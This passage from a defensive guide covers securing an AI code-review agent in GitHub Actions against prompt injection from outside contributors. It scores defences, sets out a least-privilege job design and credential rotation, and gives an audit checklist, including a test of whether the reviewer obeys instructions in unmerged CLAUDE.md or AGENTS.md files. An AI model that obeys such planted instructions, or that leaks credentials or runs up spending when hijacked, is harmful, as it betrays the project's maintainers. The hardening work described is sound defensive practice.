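The advisory-only reviewer still scored nine out of nine because none of the attacks required a merge. A stolen key, a missed flaw and a large bill all cause harm before anyone merges the change. Removing the power to merge is still worthwhile, but it prevents a different harm, which this table doesn't measure.

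The filter that allows reviews only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks in the test because they all came from outsiders. It would not have stopped an attack from a trusted person's stolen account, or an instruction file that a maintainer had already merged. It is also useless to the example project, which built the reviewer to help with outsiders' work.

The example's design is closest to the combination of three defences that left two successful attacks. Those attacks match the two things that the example's hijacked reviewer can still change, which are the wording of a comment and the balance of the model account. Nobody has measured the example's exact design, but it might do better than that combination on documentation tasks because it keeps the library's own Markdown files and leaves out only the contributor's versions.

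#### How far to trust these numbers

The scores of 5/5 and 4/5 on ordinary tasks differ by only one task. With a different set of tasks, restricting tools might have appeared to reduce the completion rate much more, or not at all.

The researchers also tested only nine attacks, which they picked to represent particular weaknesses, not at random. Even in a random sample of all possible attacks, no successes out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 30%, by the same Wilson interval as before. Each result comes from only five runs, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%.

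The results will also become outdated. Isbarov and colleagues reported the attacks to the vendors before publishing, so the vendors may have fixed some of them since. A maintainer can use the table to decide what to try first, but should rely on tests of their own setup.

### The finished example

After these changes, the example project's configuration is:

```
Policy:   pull_request_target allowed for this workflow file only
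Trigger:  a merge request opens or gets new commits
Default token permissions: none

FETCH     time limit: 5 minutes
  token    can read the public library and past workflow runs
  secrets  none
  work     stops if the day's reviews are used up
           saves the default branch without its Git history
           does not save the checkout token
           saves the title, description and diff in one text file

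REVIEW    time limit: 10 minutes
  token    no permissions
  secrets  model key, in the proxy's container only
  harness  can read and search a read-only copy of the files
           no shell, no writing tools, no network except the proxy
  proxy    allows 6 model requests of limited size

PUBLISH   time limit: 2 minutes
  token    can write to merge requests, but not to code
  secrets  none
  work     checks the review file
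           writes one plain-text comment on this merge request

Elsewhere in the project:
  tests and static analysis run in a job without secrets
  release jobs use no cache
  a maintainer must approve every merge
```

At the start, the hijacked reviewer's reach had 16 entries. The table accounts for each of them.

| Entries at the start | Number | Still within reach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
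| Merge request and public files | 1 | Yes | The reviewer has to read them |
| Repository token, the library's code, other comments | 3 | No | The review job's token has no permissions |
| Model key | 1 | No | It is in the proxy's container |
| Organisation token, 12 private repositories, web server key, web server's files, website | 5 | No | The maintainers deleted the organisation token |
| Publishing token and published package | 2 | No | The reviewer can't change anything a release job uses |
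| Runner's disk | 1 | No | The reviewer has no shell or writing tool |
| Data sent to any server | 1 | No | The container can connect only to the proxy |
| A comment on the merge request | 1 | Yes, as plain text | The reviewer has to report its findings |
| Model account's balance | 1 | Yes, up to $27 a day | The reviewer has to use the model |

In the finished design, a hijacked reviewer can read one thing and change two others. None of the three is a credential, so the reviewer can't use them to gain further access. The attacker can see the reviewer's comment, but everything the reviewer could put in it is already public.

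The publish job reads the reviewer's output and has a token that can edit other comments and approve merge requests. The maintainers can leave those rights out of the count only because the publisher treats the review as text, which the scripted tests check. If a test shows that the reviewer can choose the merge request or run a command through the publisher, the maintainers have to add those rights back to the count. The count is also valid only if the container software and the proxy have no flaw that would let an attacker through.

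If the original reviewer ever ran on a stranger's merge request, someone may already have copied its credentials. Before turning on the new version, the maintainers have to revoke the organisation token, because deleting it from the project's settings doesn't cancel a copy. They also replace the web server key, the publishing token and the model key, then try the old ones to confirm that they no longer work. Finally, they check recent releases and the library's code for unexpected changes.

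### A checklist for judging another team's reviewer

Outsiders can check much of this on a public project. Anyone can read its workflow files and comments, and anyone signed in to GitHub can usually read its job logs. Zizmor can also check a GitHub repository given only its name, though it needs an internet connection and a GitHub token. It checks the latest version of the default branch unless the user specifies another.

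| Question | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does a privileged job load the contributor's code? | A pull_request_target, workflow_run or comment-triggered job fetches the fork's branch, or the file contains `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` |
| Can the model's job change the project? | The job's log lists a write permission for its token |
| Does the checkout step leave a token behind? | The workflow doesn't set `persist-credentials` to `false` |
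| Can the job obtain a stronger token? | The model's job has `id-token: write` |
| Can the model reach its own key? | The workflow passes the key directly to the agent's step |
| Can the model run commands? | The tool list includes a shell, or there is no tool list |
| Can it read private material? | The job uses a personal or organisation-wide token, or a review mentions something private |
| Can a contributor give it instructions as if they were an owner? | The review obeys a harmless request in an unmerged CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md |
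| Can it send data elsewhere? | A test program in the agent's environment reaches an outside server |
| Does ordinary code check the output? | The model posts its own comments, or they contain working links, images or mentions |
| Can it affect a release? | A release job loads a shared cache, or uses the same self-hosted runner |
| Can it approve a change? | GitHub counts the reviewer's approval towards merging |
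| Does spending have a limit? | Every push starts another full review, however many came before it |
| Do people notice when it fails? | A failed run leaves no comment, or leaves an old review in place |
| Has the team hidden any warnings? | The zizmor configuration excludes a whole workflow file or lowers a finding's severity |

The tests of instruction files, network access and repeated pushes need the team's permission and should run on a throwaway copy. The other checks involve only reading.

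A hosted reviewer is harder to test because its workflow and logs are on the vendor's servers. A tester can read the permissions its app requests and the comments it posts, but has to ask the vendor about the rest. If the vendor won't say whether a model key or customer token is in the same environment as the model, it's safest to assume one is.
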